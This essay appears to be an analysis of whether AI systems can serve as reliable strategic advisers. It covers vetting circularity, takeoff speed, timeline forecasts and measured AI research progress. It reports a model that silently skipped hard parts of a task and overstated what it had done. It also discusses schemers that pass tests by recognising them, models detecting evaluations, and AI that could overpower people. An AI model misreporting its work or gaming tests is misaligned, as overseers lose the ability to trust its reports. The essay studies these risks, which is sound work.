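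Even correct research can lead to a wrong overall conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent is not scheming, all based on one unproven theory of how AI agents behave. To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose the agent is as likely to be a schemer as not, a harmless agent always passes, and each paper has a 20% chance of clearing a schemer. If the papers' errors are independent, all ten clear a schemer with probability 0.2¹⁰, so an agent that passes has about a one in ten million chance of being a schemer. If there is also a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case every paper clears every agent, that probability rises to about 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or 9%. Another ninety papers based on the same theory would barely lower it.

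Bowkis and colleagues do not estimate how likely this kind of failure is. Greenblatt partly answers them by arguing that human safety researchers disagree enormously and would face the same difficulties if they did the work themselves. Fallibility alone is therefore no reason to prefer people to AI systems. That is fair, but it does not address the claim that AI errors are harder to spot than human ones. Whether they are is an empirical question, and experiments with AI judges have begun to address parts of it.

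### Starting with work that people can check

In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests avoiding much of the circularity by automating the research in a particular order. Some alignment research aims to improve a metric, such as how often a model flatters its users. Much of the rest resembles ordinary science, where researchers can test an interpretation by running another experiment. What Carlsmith calls conceptual research cannot be settled by experiments or formal proofs, so people can only think about it and argue. He would first automate the work that can be checked experimentally or formally. The resulting AI workforce could then run huge numbers of experiments on ways of checking the conceptual work. It could test methods in which AI systems help people evaluate other systems' output, develop tools for reading a model's internal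 workings, and study how behaviour on easy tasks carries over to hard ones.

Carlsmith's plan could itself become circular. He aims for AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as top human experts. If reaching that milestone took a great deal of conceptual work that people could not do without AI help, then to avoid circularity the help would have to come from systems that had not reached it. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that no major conceptual advance is necessary. He concedes that the argument for trusting such a system would be partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many different pieces of evidence into one assessment of risk.

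Bowkis and colleagues expect serious errors at that point, because the pieces of evidence may share a mistake. Carlsmith's order of work still helps, because it leaves people less to decide by judgement alone and gives them better tools for deciding it. I expect it to help less with political advice than with alignment research. His examples of conceptual research include futurism and certain kinds of political debate, and much advice on sharing power between countries mixes the two.

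### When the circle is vicious

It is reasonable to demand that at least some of the evidence for an adviser would probably have come out differently if the adviser were bad. Roxanne's notes fail this standard because a broken gauge would have produced them too, whereas a check with a dipstick meets it. Demanding that every source be vetted before any is relied on is less reasonable, because nobody could do it. As ancient sceptics saw, people need reliable sources to find out which beliefs are true, and need some true beliefs to find out which sources are reliable. Ministers also take advice from economists whose reasoning they cannot follow.

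By this standard, using AI to vet an AI adviser is viciously circular when whatever is wrong with the adviser would also distort its marks. An AI system can safely write or mark the test if something else can expose a bad result. For example, people can safely accept a mathematical proof from an untrustworthy system if they have a sound proof-checking program and have confirmed that the theorem is the one they wanted. Similarly, an AI examiner can set forecasting questions for an adviser, and people can check the answers against what has happened six months later.

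Similar checks are possible for some tasks that seem too vague to check. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing whether a method of AI-assisted checking leads non-experts to the right answer on questions that only experts can grade. They also suggest giving AI systems research problems that people solved after the systems' training data ends, and having one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another looks for them with AI help. Greenblatt would use unpublished research in the same way. In all these cases, people know the answer without relying on the system being tested.

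Such checks can reveal honest errors and show whether several advisers tend to fail on the same questions. They are much weaker against an adviser that is scheming, which can answer well whenever it suspects a test. They also cover only questions with known answers, and an adviser that does well on those may do badly on others. This problem is less serious than circularity, but it can be just as hard to solve when the new questions differ greatly from the old. Alston took a source to be reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs in the kinds of situation where people normally use it. An adviser could meet that standard and still be unreliable in an intelligence explosion, where nobody has yet had to use one.

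AI systems may be able to help vet AI advisers, but each AI examiner would also need vetting, so adding more of them cannot replace independent evidence. Some of that evidence takes time to collect. A two-year forecast can't be compared with the outcome for two years, however fast the adviser thinks, although tests on past events that developers have kept out of the training data can shorten the wait. Until enough evidence exists, a government can use the system for the parts of a decision that its own staff can check. If an AI adviser finds a loophole in a draft treaty, for instance, a lawyer can read the clause and confirm whether the loophole exists.

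## Models and forecasts of what is automated first, and how long the gap lasts

Developers need graded results both to train an AI adviser and to vet one. An experiment can show within hours whether an AI system's proposed change to a training method helps, but nobody may ever know whether its advice to sign a treaty was good. This is the main reason to expect AI systems to automate the work of AI researchers and engineers before they have reliable strategic judgement. AI could then be changing the world very quickly while still giving worse advice about those changes than a good human expert would. How many decisions fall into this gap depends on how long it lasts and how much happens during it.

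### Why AI research may come first

In his Dwarkesh Podcast episode, Ryan Greenblatt describes how a developer could train a model to do AI research. The developer gives the model a small amount of compute, such as eight chips, and asks it to train a tiny language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The model can change the tiny model's design, settings or training procedure. A program measures the result, and the developer reinforces whatever worked. Similar exercises could involve image classifiers or models that play video games, and the developer could run huge numbers of them.

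Greenblatt thinks AI research is in some ways even better suited to this kind of training than mathematics. A researcher trying to halve a training time can see when the work is halfway there, while a mathematician often can't tell whether a proof is close. Improvements to AI systems also tend to add up without interfering with each other, and AI companies are trying hard to make their models good at AI research.

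*Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introductory essay to a 2026 special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, argues that AI will enter business strategy where people can best measure its performance, which may not be where the reasoning is deepest. The essay ranks strategic tasks by the reasoning they require. Forecasting from existing trends ranks lowest, followed by estimating the effect of a familiar action and then of an action the company has never tried. Inventing a new way for a business to work ranks highest, and the data needed to judge such an idea mostly don't exist until somebody pays to launch it.

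The essay ranks separately how much freedom organisations give AI, from summarising information to making a chief executive's decisions. It expects this freedom to depend on four conditions:

- People can score the decisions credibly and repeatedly.
- They can contain or reverse mistakes.
- They can say what a good result is, in a way that is hard to game.
- They can hold someone responsible.

Share trading met the scoring condition early. Once a verified measure showed that machines traded better, competition quickly pushed firms to hand decisions to them. A power-sharing deal between the United States and China would do badly on all four conditions. The two governments cannot repeat it, they might be unable to reverse a mistake, they disagree about what a good result would be, and no court could hold the adviser to account. They would therefore have reason to withhold authority from an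 AI system even if it were very good at designing such deals. The essay's argument is mainly about when organisations will delegate, but a lack of reliable scores also makes it harder to train a good adviser.

Alignment research is also harder to score than research that makes AI systems more capable. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, argues that automation will favour capability research for this reason. A program can check whether code runs or a mathematical answer is right, but honesty and willingness to accept correction are harder to define and measure. Measurements are even less reliable when models recognise that they are being tested. Lermen cites Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, in which tools for reading the model's internal workings found signs that it recognised a test in 29% of transcripts, though the model mentioned this in only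 about 1%.

To see why the order matters, suppose that capability research speeds up tenfold in January 2030, but safety research does not until January 2032. In those two years, developers would make as much capability progress as they would have made in twenty years at the old pace, but only two years' worth of safety progress.

Safety and capability research each include some work that AI could speed up more easily than the rest. Testing models for dangerous abilities is largely engineering, so AI could speed it up early, while alignment theory depends more on insight. Some capability research, such as improving how developers train the largest models, needs so much compute for each experiment that extra AI researchers may add little. Once models can carry out tasks that last months, simply testing whether a new model is more capable may also take months, while some safety experiments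 will still take hours. Quick feedback and commercial incentives probably still put capability research ahead overall, but nobody has good measurements of the gap.

### Why strategic judgement may not lag far behind

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, separates coding from "research taste", the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. In the model, AI cannot fully automate AI research until its taste matches that of the best human researcher. If research taste is much the same as strategic judgement, a system that could run an AI laboratory would already have much of what a government wants from an adviser.

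The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, doubts that developers can train the most important part of research so easily. His example is the discovery of scaling laws, which predict how a model improves as developers increase its size and training data. That discovery required a new way of thinking about the problem, which an exercise that rewards faster training might not produce. If he is right, AI research automation will come later than Greenblatt expects, and the gap may be shorter because strategic judgement will have had more time to catch up.

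Greenblatt replies that machine learning is a shallow field compared with mathematics, and that anyone can explain scaling laws quickly. He thinks AI systems are more likely to lack a feel for details, such as which training methods will work. If so, research taste is weaker evidence of strategic judgement, because researchers can develop that feel through thousands of quick experiments, which are not possible in diplomacy, where no one can rerun a summit with different opening offers.

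Models could still gain some ability at tasks they haven't practiced directly. Greenblatt expects automated researchers to be good general scientists, far better than people at tasks with quick feedback and about as good as people at the rest. He also expects practice on small exercises to carry over fairly well to real AI research. Diplomacy is further from those exercises, partly because the other side may be trying to mislead the adviser, but models also learn from a great deal of writing about history and politics.

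Checking forecasts against later events can help people vet an AI adviser and could also help developers train one. In *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the strategy scholar Felipe Csaszar calls for benchmarks and other tools that would let AI learn how present actions lead to better results. Simulations could provide some evidence of these effects before the real results arrive.

Grading advice by its results should work quite well for pricing or acquisitions, where there are many past cases. It would work less well for treaties between great powers, which are few and whose outcomes depend partly on luck. Feedback would also be slow. If results take six months to arrive, a developer gets two rounds of feedback a year, while an automated researcher may get several in a day.

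Demand might bring strategic tools early despite these difficulties. Companies and governments would pay well for better advice than their competitors get, and they could provide records of past decisions or hire experts to grade the tools' answers. Philanthropists could fund tools that help governments handle AI. But most commercial demand would be for advice on making money, where developers can already measure results fairly well.

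I think these arguments make a long gap in ability less likely, but they don't reverse the expected order of automation. They give less reason to expect a drop in the time it takes to show that an adviser is good.

### The window in which AI can help

Carlsmith describes a window in which AI systems are capable enough to help substantially with safety but cannot yet overpower people. During this window, people could use AI to improve oversight, find security flaws and study more capable systems before deploying them. They might also use it to negotiate and monitor agreements that would give them more time.

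The length of this window depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose that AI becomes very useful for safety at a capability of 100 and able to overpower people at 400, which is two doublings later. If capability doubles every six months, the window lasts a year, but if it doubles every month, the window lasts two months. A government that needs three months to approve a new security system would have time to use it only in the first case.

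There may be no period when AI is very useful for safety research but not yet dangerous. The most useful safety research might need the same planning ability that would let a system outwit its overseers. A scheming system might also do poor safety work while remaining just as dangerous. Or an AI system might become useful for safety research only after developers had already used it to build a dangerous successor.

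Better computer security and tighter limits on what AI systems can control would make the window end later, because those systems would have to be more capable before they could overpower anyone. Preparing research questions, data and tests in advance would also make it start earlier, since people could get useful safety work out of weaker systems.

The need for safety work may be greatest when AI is somewhat, but not vastly, better than people at many tasks. Weaker systems would struggle to acquire a power base or run a leading AI laboratory in secret. By the time much stronger systems arrive, AI researchers may have worked out how to build them safely. In between, AI might greatly speed up capability research but help little with safety or strategy. If so, an agreement to slow down would be most valuable during that period, but governments would have to negotiate it earlier.

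### How AI research could speed itself up

"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A takeoff can be fast even if developers get no new chips, because AI systems can improve the software that runs on existing chips. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) modelled this case for Forethought.

Davidson and Houlden's model starts with the initial speed-up that developers get from fully automating AI research. It allows for diminishing returns when more AI researchers work in parallel, and for a limit on how far better software can improve AI. They regard their estimates of that limit as especially speculative. The fourth main parameter, *r*, measures the returns to software research as the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

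Leaving aside the limit and the problem of working in parallel, if *r* is 2, software efficiency doubles twice when total research effort doubles, so the same chips can run four times as many AI researchers. The next doubling of total effort requires twice as much research as the last, but four times as many researchers are doing it, so it takes half as long. If *r* is 0.5, the number of researchers rises only about 1.4-fold, and the next doubling takes about 1.4 times as long. Progress therefore accelerates if *r* is above 1 and, unless developers add compute, slows down if it is below 1.

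Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. A year of progress here means all the progress made in a year at recent rates, including progress from extra compute. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact figures.

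The AI Futures Project instead models how quickly AI systems' research taste improves. With its median parameters, each doubling of the speed-up from AI would take 20% longer than the last if only taste improved. In 38% of its simulations the doublings get faster, and in 17% each takes less than 70% as long as the one before.

These ratios make a great deal of difference over several doublings. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the last, ten doublings take

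4 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰) ÷ 0.3 ≈ 13 months.

If each takes 1.2 times as long as the one before, ten take about 104 months, or more than eight and a half years. This calculation leaves out growth in compute and further improvements in coding. The full model includes both, and they make takeoff faster.

Extra compute may be hard to replace. Greenblatt's median expectation is that once AI systems match the best human AI researchers, four or five years of AI progress will happen in a single year. Roughly five years of progress separate GPT-3 from Mythos 5, and he estimates that Mythos used a little over a thousand times as much training compute as GPT-3. To make that much progress in a year without the extra compute, automated researchers would have to make up nearly all of the difference with better methods.

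Patel points out that many researchers were trying to make language models reason in 2022, but they succeeded only once much more compute was available. Greenblatt accepts that compute was very helpful, partly because it lets researchers get results despite bugs and badly chosen settings. He thinks a huge number of skilled AI workers who made fewer mistakes would also help a lot. The largest disagreement about takeoff speed may be over how far such workers could replace compute. Existing laboratories offer only limited evidence on this because none has had millions of expert researchers.

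### Forecasts of the dates

The first milestone in the AI Futures Project's forecasts is an "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, put his median forecast for this milestone in late 2029. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median to mid-2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

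Part of Kokotajlo's change came from revising how long a coding task AI must be able to complete before it can replace human coders. He had thought AI would need an 80% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person three years, but after seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he lowered the task length to one year. By August the AI Futures Project was unsure whether any particular task length was the right threshold, so it gave more weight to "coding uplift", which is how many times faster software engineers work because of AI.

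Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2, that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that puts the automated coder in May 2028.

His starting figure is uncertain. An Anthropic staff survey put uplift at 4, while a study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low. With the other two estimates unchanged, starting from 4 moves the date earlier, to about September 2027, and starting from 1.04 moves it later, to spring 2030. So even this large disagreement about how much AI helps today changes the date by less than three years, if the gain keeps doubling at the same rate.

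The August update also extrapolated AI company revenue and the length of coding tasks, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as some reason for more confidence, but it is a weak one because the same forecasters chose the inputs for all three methods and acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, gives a 60% chance that an automated coder will arrive by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. All these forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so if a government slowed development, later dates would not prove them wrong.

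An automated coder does only part of AI research, and superintelligence is further off still. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance that going from automated coder to superintelligence would take less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would take less than three. In August the group updated its forecasting model to include the time developers need to train a new AI model before they can benefit from better software. This made very fast takeoffs less likely, though Lifland and Kokotajlo still expect a faster takeoff than the forecasting model predicts.

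For the timing objection, the more relevant interval is between the automation of AI research and AI that gives excellent strategic advice. Greenblatt forecasts a similar interval. He expects full automation of AI research in about 2030 or 2031, and AI that can beat people at any job, including politics, in about 2033. Yet he also expects the second milestone to follow within about a year of the first. These forecasts are compatible because a few possible futures with very long gaps can delay the median date for the second milestone without changing the typical gap much.

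The AI Futures Project has a similar milestone, AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That should include strategy, so the time between automating AI research and reaching this milestone gives a rough upper limit on the gap in ability. But the group warns that its model converts skill at AI research into general ability only very roughly. A short gap in the model is weak evidence that skill at AI research will carry over to strategy, because the model largely assumes that it will.

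Other forecasts put automation much later. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, which the AI Futures Project cites, respondents gave a median of 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for machines being able to do every human occupation. The 69-year gap between answers to such similar questions suggests that many respondents had no settled view. Even Lifland, in December 2025, gave a 10% chance that full coding automation would come after 2085.

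Progress could also slow after AI research is automated, if experiments take too long or good ideas and hardware become scarce. New AI systems may then spread slowly through the economy, because firms have to reorganise their work and regulators have to approve new products. Each early decision would be less rushed, but people would also make a larger number of ordinary decisions, such as annual budgets, before superhuman advice arrived.

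Governments can also affect the speed. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

### The same gap at two speeds

Suppose AI systems fully automate AI research in January 2031 and match the best human strategists in January 2032. Testing and procurement take another six months, so officials start using the advice in July 2032. In a fast takeoff, AI progresses four times as fast as before, which is the lower end of Greenblatt's median expectation. In a slow takeoff, the pace doesn't change.

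The decisions below, with invented deadlines, fall due either when AI has made a certain amount of further progress or on a fixed date.

| Decision | When it falls due | Date in a fast takeoff | Date in a slow takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may use a powerful new model | After six months' worth of progress | Mid-February 2031 | July 2031 |
| Whether to pause training while safety research catches up | After two years' worth | July 2031 | January 2033 |
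| Whether two rival countries share power | After three and a half years' worth | Mid-November 2031 | July 2034 |
| How much a government spends on compute | On a fixed budget date | December 2031 | December 2031 |

All four decisions are forced in the fast takeoff, because they are due before July 2032. In the slow takeoff, only the decisions about access and the budget are forced. The gap in ability is twelve months in both cases, but far more happens during it when takeoff is fast.

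Strategic judgement might instead improve along with the rest of AI, lagging by a year's worth of progress rather than a calendar year. In the fast takeoff, AI would then match the best strategists in April 2031, and officials could use its advice from October. That would be in time for the power-sharing deal and the budget, but the decisions about access and the pause would still have to be made before the advice was available. Nothing would change in the slow takeoff, where a year's worth of progress still takes a year.

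Testing and procurement now take six months, twice as long as the gap in ability in the fast takeoff. If officials could cut that to one month without making the tests less reliable, advice would be ready in May 2031, and only the decision about access would still have to be made without it. In the slow takeoff, the same cut would bring the advice forward to February 2032, still too late for the decisions about access and the budget.

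## Measured progress in AI research and in strategic judgement

Forecasts of the gap between AI systems' ability to do AI research and their strategic judgement depend on guesses about how quickly each improves. Researchers have measured progress in AI research in several ways, but strategic judgement much less, partly because answers to strategic questions are hard to grade.

Strategic judgement includes prediction, choice and framing. If the United States is considering a power-sharing deal with China, an adviser may have to predict whether China would accept a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources, and then choose between offering 20% and 40%. Framing comes before both and means working out which questions to consider. For example, the two countries might do better to negotiate first about inspecting each other's data centres. A test that gives an AI system a ready-made question cannot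 measure framing, however hard the question is.

### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer for humans. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success.

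A model with a two-hour horizon can still fail at shorter tasks. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the time horizon at about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR needs tasks that a model often fails to locate its horizon, and it has too few of these for the strongest models, so its chart can no longer show how fast those models are improving.

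METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check. The people it times know little about the project beyond those instructions, so the work resembles what a company might give a new freelancer. AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. METR's time horizon therefore probably overstates how much professional work a model can finish, even in software. Task length is also a poor guide to the difficulty of a strategic decision. A minister may need only an afternoon to decide whether to sign a treaty, and by METR's measure that would be a short task.

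### Carrying out research and choosing the next step

Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. This is close to the training exercise that Greenblatt described. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic sets the goal and the metric in advance, so the test measures how well a model carries out research that someone else has defined.

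Anthropic has also tested how well its models choose the next step in research. Its staff looked through sessions from early 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. They picked 129 moments at which the researcher went in an unhelpful direction, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the AI or the researcher had proposed the better step. It chose the AI's step in 51% of cases for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and in 64% for Mythos Preview.

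These figures do not mean that Mythos Preview has better research judgement than Anthropic's researchers. A much weaker chess player could often improve on a grandmaster's moves if shown only the ones the grandmaster later regretted. Anthropic acknowledges this and uses the human choices as a fixed baseline for comparing models. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain, because with 129 moments chance could move either figure by eight or nine percentage points. The judge was also a Claude model, and may favour suggestions like those Claude models make.

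The researchers chose the problem in every case, so the test doesn't measure skill at framing problems. Anthropic says Claude still has large gaps in its ability to choose goals in both engineering and research. It also suggests that these gaps matter less than they seem to, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, AI could speed up AI research a great deal without good judgement about what to study.

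In April 2026, Anthropic published a test that covered a whole research project. Agents running on Claude worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The test measured how much of the gap they could close between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers closed roughly 23% of this gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

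The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and decided how to score it, so this test doesn't cover framing either. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic releases. A near-perfect score on a well-defined problem therefore didn't mean the agents had found a method a developer could rely on.

### How much of the research AI leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduced an index meant to measure AI's share of the company's research directly. The index is based on six levels of automation, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no person is involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the two levels that matter most at present. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4,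 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of it had reached AL5.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic produced the ratings. The company drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records for July, including workplace chat messages on Slack. It sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories in the most detailed tier. Claude then examined how staff did each kind of work and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

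An AI system is therefore rating how much of the work AI systems do. If Claude tends to overstate its own contribution, both the investigation and the rating could contain the same error. People can check this because the staff who did the work know how much help they needed. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor measures like this one.

The index can also rise sharply when AI improves only a little. Suppose a researcher used to correct Claude several times during a task and now needs to correct it only at the end. That change may move the task from "collaborates" to "leads", and if thousands of similar tasks are close to that threshold, they may all cross it within a few months. The index also doesn't measure the quality of the work, or whether the 74% that Claude doesn't lead includes the most important decisions.

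### Whether the research is going faster

A company could automate much of its research without making faster progress, for example if its staff spent the time they saved waiting for experiments to finish. METR investigated Anthropic's pace between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent eleven weeks on the investigation, reviewed the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

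According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On the benchmarks Anthropic uses, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up because it was also unsure how to interpret the evidence. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. Its best guess, which it called very uncertain, was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

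Anthropic's earlier estimates of the speed-up were somewhat lower than METR's because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its September report on Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 in its report on Haiku 5.5. The result seems to have surprised METR, which had not expected substantial acceleration. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

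None of this establishes a sustained doubling. Lorica notes that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress look fast. Outsiders can check little of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, arguing that publishing the details could show other companies how to go faster.

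The doubling is much smaller than the gains Anthropic's staff report in their own work. In informal Slack polls in October, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated those polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median answer was a fourfold gain. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a similar survey in its February risk report, because of the small sample and how Anthropic worded the questions.

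The amount of code written is a more objective measure, though also a flawed one. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain, since more code isn't always better. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculated that if each line is as good as before, AI coding agents must still have more than doubled what each researcher gets done, though others at METR disagree.

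These figures can all be roughly right at once. Suppose a research project used to take 100 days, and AI makes 50 days of the work eight times as fast but doesn't speed up the rest. The project now takes 50 + 50 ÷ 8, or about 56 days. That is only 1.8 times as fast overall, close to what METR found for Anthropic.

We can't tell from METR's figure for the speed of research whether AI research is now held back by people's poor judgement and slow choice of goals or by a shortage of chips. The unchanged half could be judgement or time spent waiting for experiments to run, and the arithmetic would be the same. McCandlish's statement partly supports the first explanation, since he summarises METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

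### Tests of business and government strategy

Forecasting contests are the easiest way to test one part of strategic judgement, prediction, because AI systems and people can be scored on the probabilities they give for the same future events. Somebody else chooses the questions, so the contests don't test whether an AI system can identify which questions are worth asking. A government could use a system that beats human forecasters to estimate the chance that a rival will accept an offer, but its officials would still have to come up with the offer.

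Business researchers have tested AI on strategy more broadly. *Can AI Do Strategy?* cites studies in which AI systems generated and assessed proposals for companies. The systems rivalled experienced professionals at producing plausible strategies and options, especially plans for new businesses. These studies test choice, and perhaps some framing when a system has to come up with the options itself. They are limited evidence that the strategies would work, because a plan for a new business can persuade an experienced reader and still fail, and the only way to find out is to start the business.

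The essay also describes what people still do when they use AI for strategy. At the lowest of its four levels, where AI is strongest, the system forecasts demand and managers decide which forecasts matter. At the next level, AI estimates the effects of possible actions, such as buying another company, while people set the objectives and list the actions to consider. A good score at either level therefore partly reflects how people framed the problem. The essay lists how to measure success and progress in strategy as an open question.

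Governments can't stage a real crisis as an experiment, so researchers use simulations. For *AI as Strategist* (2026), the political scientist Michael Mazarr ran strategy scenarios with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. He had the models respond to one another's moves and then discuss what the exercise had shown. They probed for advantage at a speed that he thinks could mean dozens of moves a day between real governments. Even models that recognised the danger of escalation could be drawn into moves and countermoves that led towards conflict.

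Mazarr calls this evidence anecdotal because he used few scenarios and few models. His exercises mainly test the models' choices, since he set up the situations himself. They reveal a tendency that a government should know about before it consults such a system, but they don't show whether AI has worse strategic judgement than people, who also escalate crises they know are dangerous. Experienced officials would have to play the same scenarios to allow that comparison.

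Even with human players, somebody would have to decide what counts as a good result. A player who backs down avoids a war in the simulation but might invite a worse one after the simulation ends. Researchers can rerun a simulated crisis hundreds of times, but each result depends on how they have programmed or instructed the other side to behave, so a strategy that works well against Gemini may fail against the Chinese government.

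### Work that looks better than it is

If people grade strategic advice by how convincing it is, an AI system can get better marks without giving better advice. Greenblatt thinks something like this is already happening. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), he wrote that AI systems seem to be improving faster at making their work look good than at making it good, especially on tasks that are hard to check. He often thought a project was going well and later realised that the AI had been much less useful than it seemed.

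In one case, he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment on language models and test some further ideas. It often skipped substantial parts of the project without saying so in its final account. These were typically the harder parts, where a failure would have been more obvious. When he asked directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it usually admitted that it hadn't. On conceptual work and writing, where no program can check the result, he found that AI systems often seemed to barely try.

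This is one expert's experience, mostly with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and he points out that he uses them in unusual ways. He often gives them very difficult tasks and lets them work for a long time without supervision, which probably makes the problem more common. Newer models may behave better. He gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on work like his, but he thought similar problems would very likely persist on tasks where human experts often disagree, which include advising on a treaty.

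His observation also affects how much weight to give the business studies. Someone who reads a proposal for an hour is in much the same position as Greenblatt was before he discovered what was missing. Appearance has less effect on the score when a program times a piece of code. If the appearance of AI work is improving faster than its quality, expert ratings will tend to overstate progress in strategy more than automatic scores overstate progress in AI research.

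Researchers have measured framing least of all. Framing means turning a vague worry into a precise question that someone could investigate, such as defining deception by an AI system clearly enough to write a test for it. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) looked for evidence on how well AI can do this. He described the quantitative evidence as "Thin!" and asked readers for good benchmarks. In his view, AI can help by suggesting twenty possible definitions, but a person still has to recognise which one captures the original worry. He expected strategic judgement to be the last part of alignment research that AI automates. His paper is a personal note from March 2026, before Anthropic published its results for Mythos Preview, and much of it reports conversations with other researchers.

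### What can be compared

Within AI research, measurements suggest that AI is better at carrying out work than at deciding what work to do. Mythos Preview far outperformed a skilled person at speeding up code, yet Anthropic still sees large gaps in Claude's ability to choose goals. Claude agents far outscored two researchers on a safety problem, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it. This evidence comes from one company, and none of it directly tests how well AI chooses problems.

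Nobody has shown that AI is better at AI research than at strategic judgement in government. There is no way to convert a 16-hour time horizon or a 26% share of research into a quality of advice about China. METR found that time horizons in other fields rose at similar rates but from different levels, so fast progress in software doesn't show how good AI is elsewhere. Researchers have measured strategic judgement so poorly that the tests described here can't show whether AI systems already give better advice on treaties than most diplomats, or much worse advice.

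That is still a problem for anyone who wants to wait for AI advice, because a minister who has no good way to test an adviser has no good grounds for trusting it. Progress in AI research is better measured, but there is still room for dispute. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

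| Measure | Latest result | Who measured it | What it omits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
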